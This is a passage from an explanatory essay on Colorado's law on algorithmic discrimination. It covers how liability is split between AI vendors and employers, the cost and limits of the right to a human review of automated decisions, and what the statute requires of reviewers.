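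Dividing the fault can also leave the applicant with less money. Suppose a court awards him $50,000 and puts 60% of the fault on a vendor that is bankrupt. He would receive only $20,000, from the employer, unless existing law lets him claim the full amount from either company. The GDPR allows such a claim when both companies are responsible for damage from the same data processing, and the company that pays can recover the other's share.

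A large vendor might use its contract to make a small employer cover all such claims. Colorado's law voids clauses that shift liability for a company's own part in a discriminatory decision. A vendor can still protect itself against uses it never intended if it gave the employer the required documentation. Both companies can also buy insurance. Vendors should now have a reason to test for discrimination, because they can no longer pass the whole cost of a bad result to their customers.

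### The case for limits

Most rejected applicants would still be rejected after a perfect review. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, 70 of the 950 people below the top 50 were well qualified. If 5% of the 950 ask for a review and each review takes half an hour, the employer would spend about 24 hours on 48 requests. That is about half the time it would take to read all 950 applications for three minutes each. If those who ask are typical, the reviews would find three or four well-qualified people, but the employer may have only one job to offer.

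This argument is weaker when an organisation can grant every deserving request. A bank can lend to another good borrower, and a tax authority can cancel another wrong debt, without taking anything from the next person. The harm also matters, since half an hour of an official's time is much easier to justify for an order to repay €12,000 than for a store card.

Fraud is a better reason for limits. If a bank overturns refusals whenever someone sends a new payslip, people with forged payslips will also ask for reviews. The reviewer then has to check the documents with the employer, which delays honest borrowers. The August draft let companies refuse requests for data or correction if they had a documented, good-faith belief that the request was fraudulent or abusive. The statute also protects the confidentiality of legally required fraud-prevention programmes.

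The statute requires a review by a trained person who has the authority to override the decision, looks at the primary evidence and does not default to the model's output. Without the last two conditions, a trained manager could confirm every refusal from the score alone. Some of the business objections go too far. Crenshaw describes the statute as requiring only the training and authority, and criticises the October draft for adding to those requirements.

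Nobody yet knows how many people will use Colorado's right to review or how often a review will change the result. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year on enforcement actions and the grace periods offered to companies. The law doesn't require anyone to count requests for review or the decisions that reviewers reverse.
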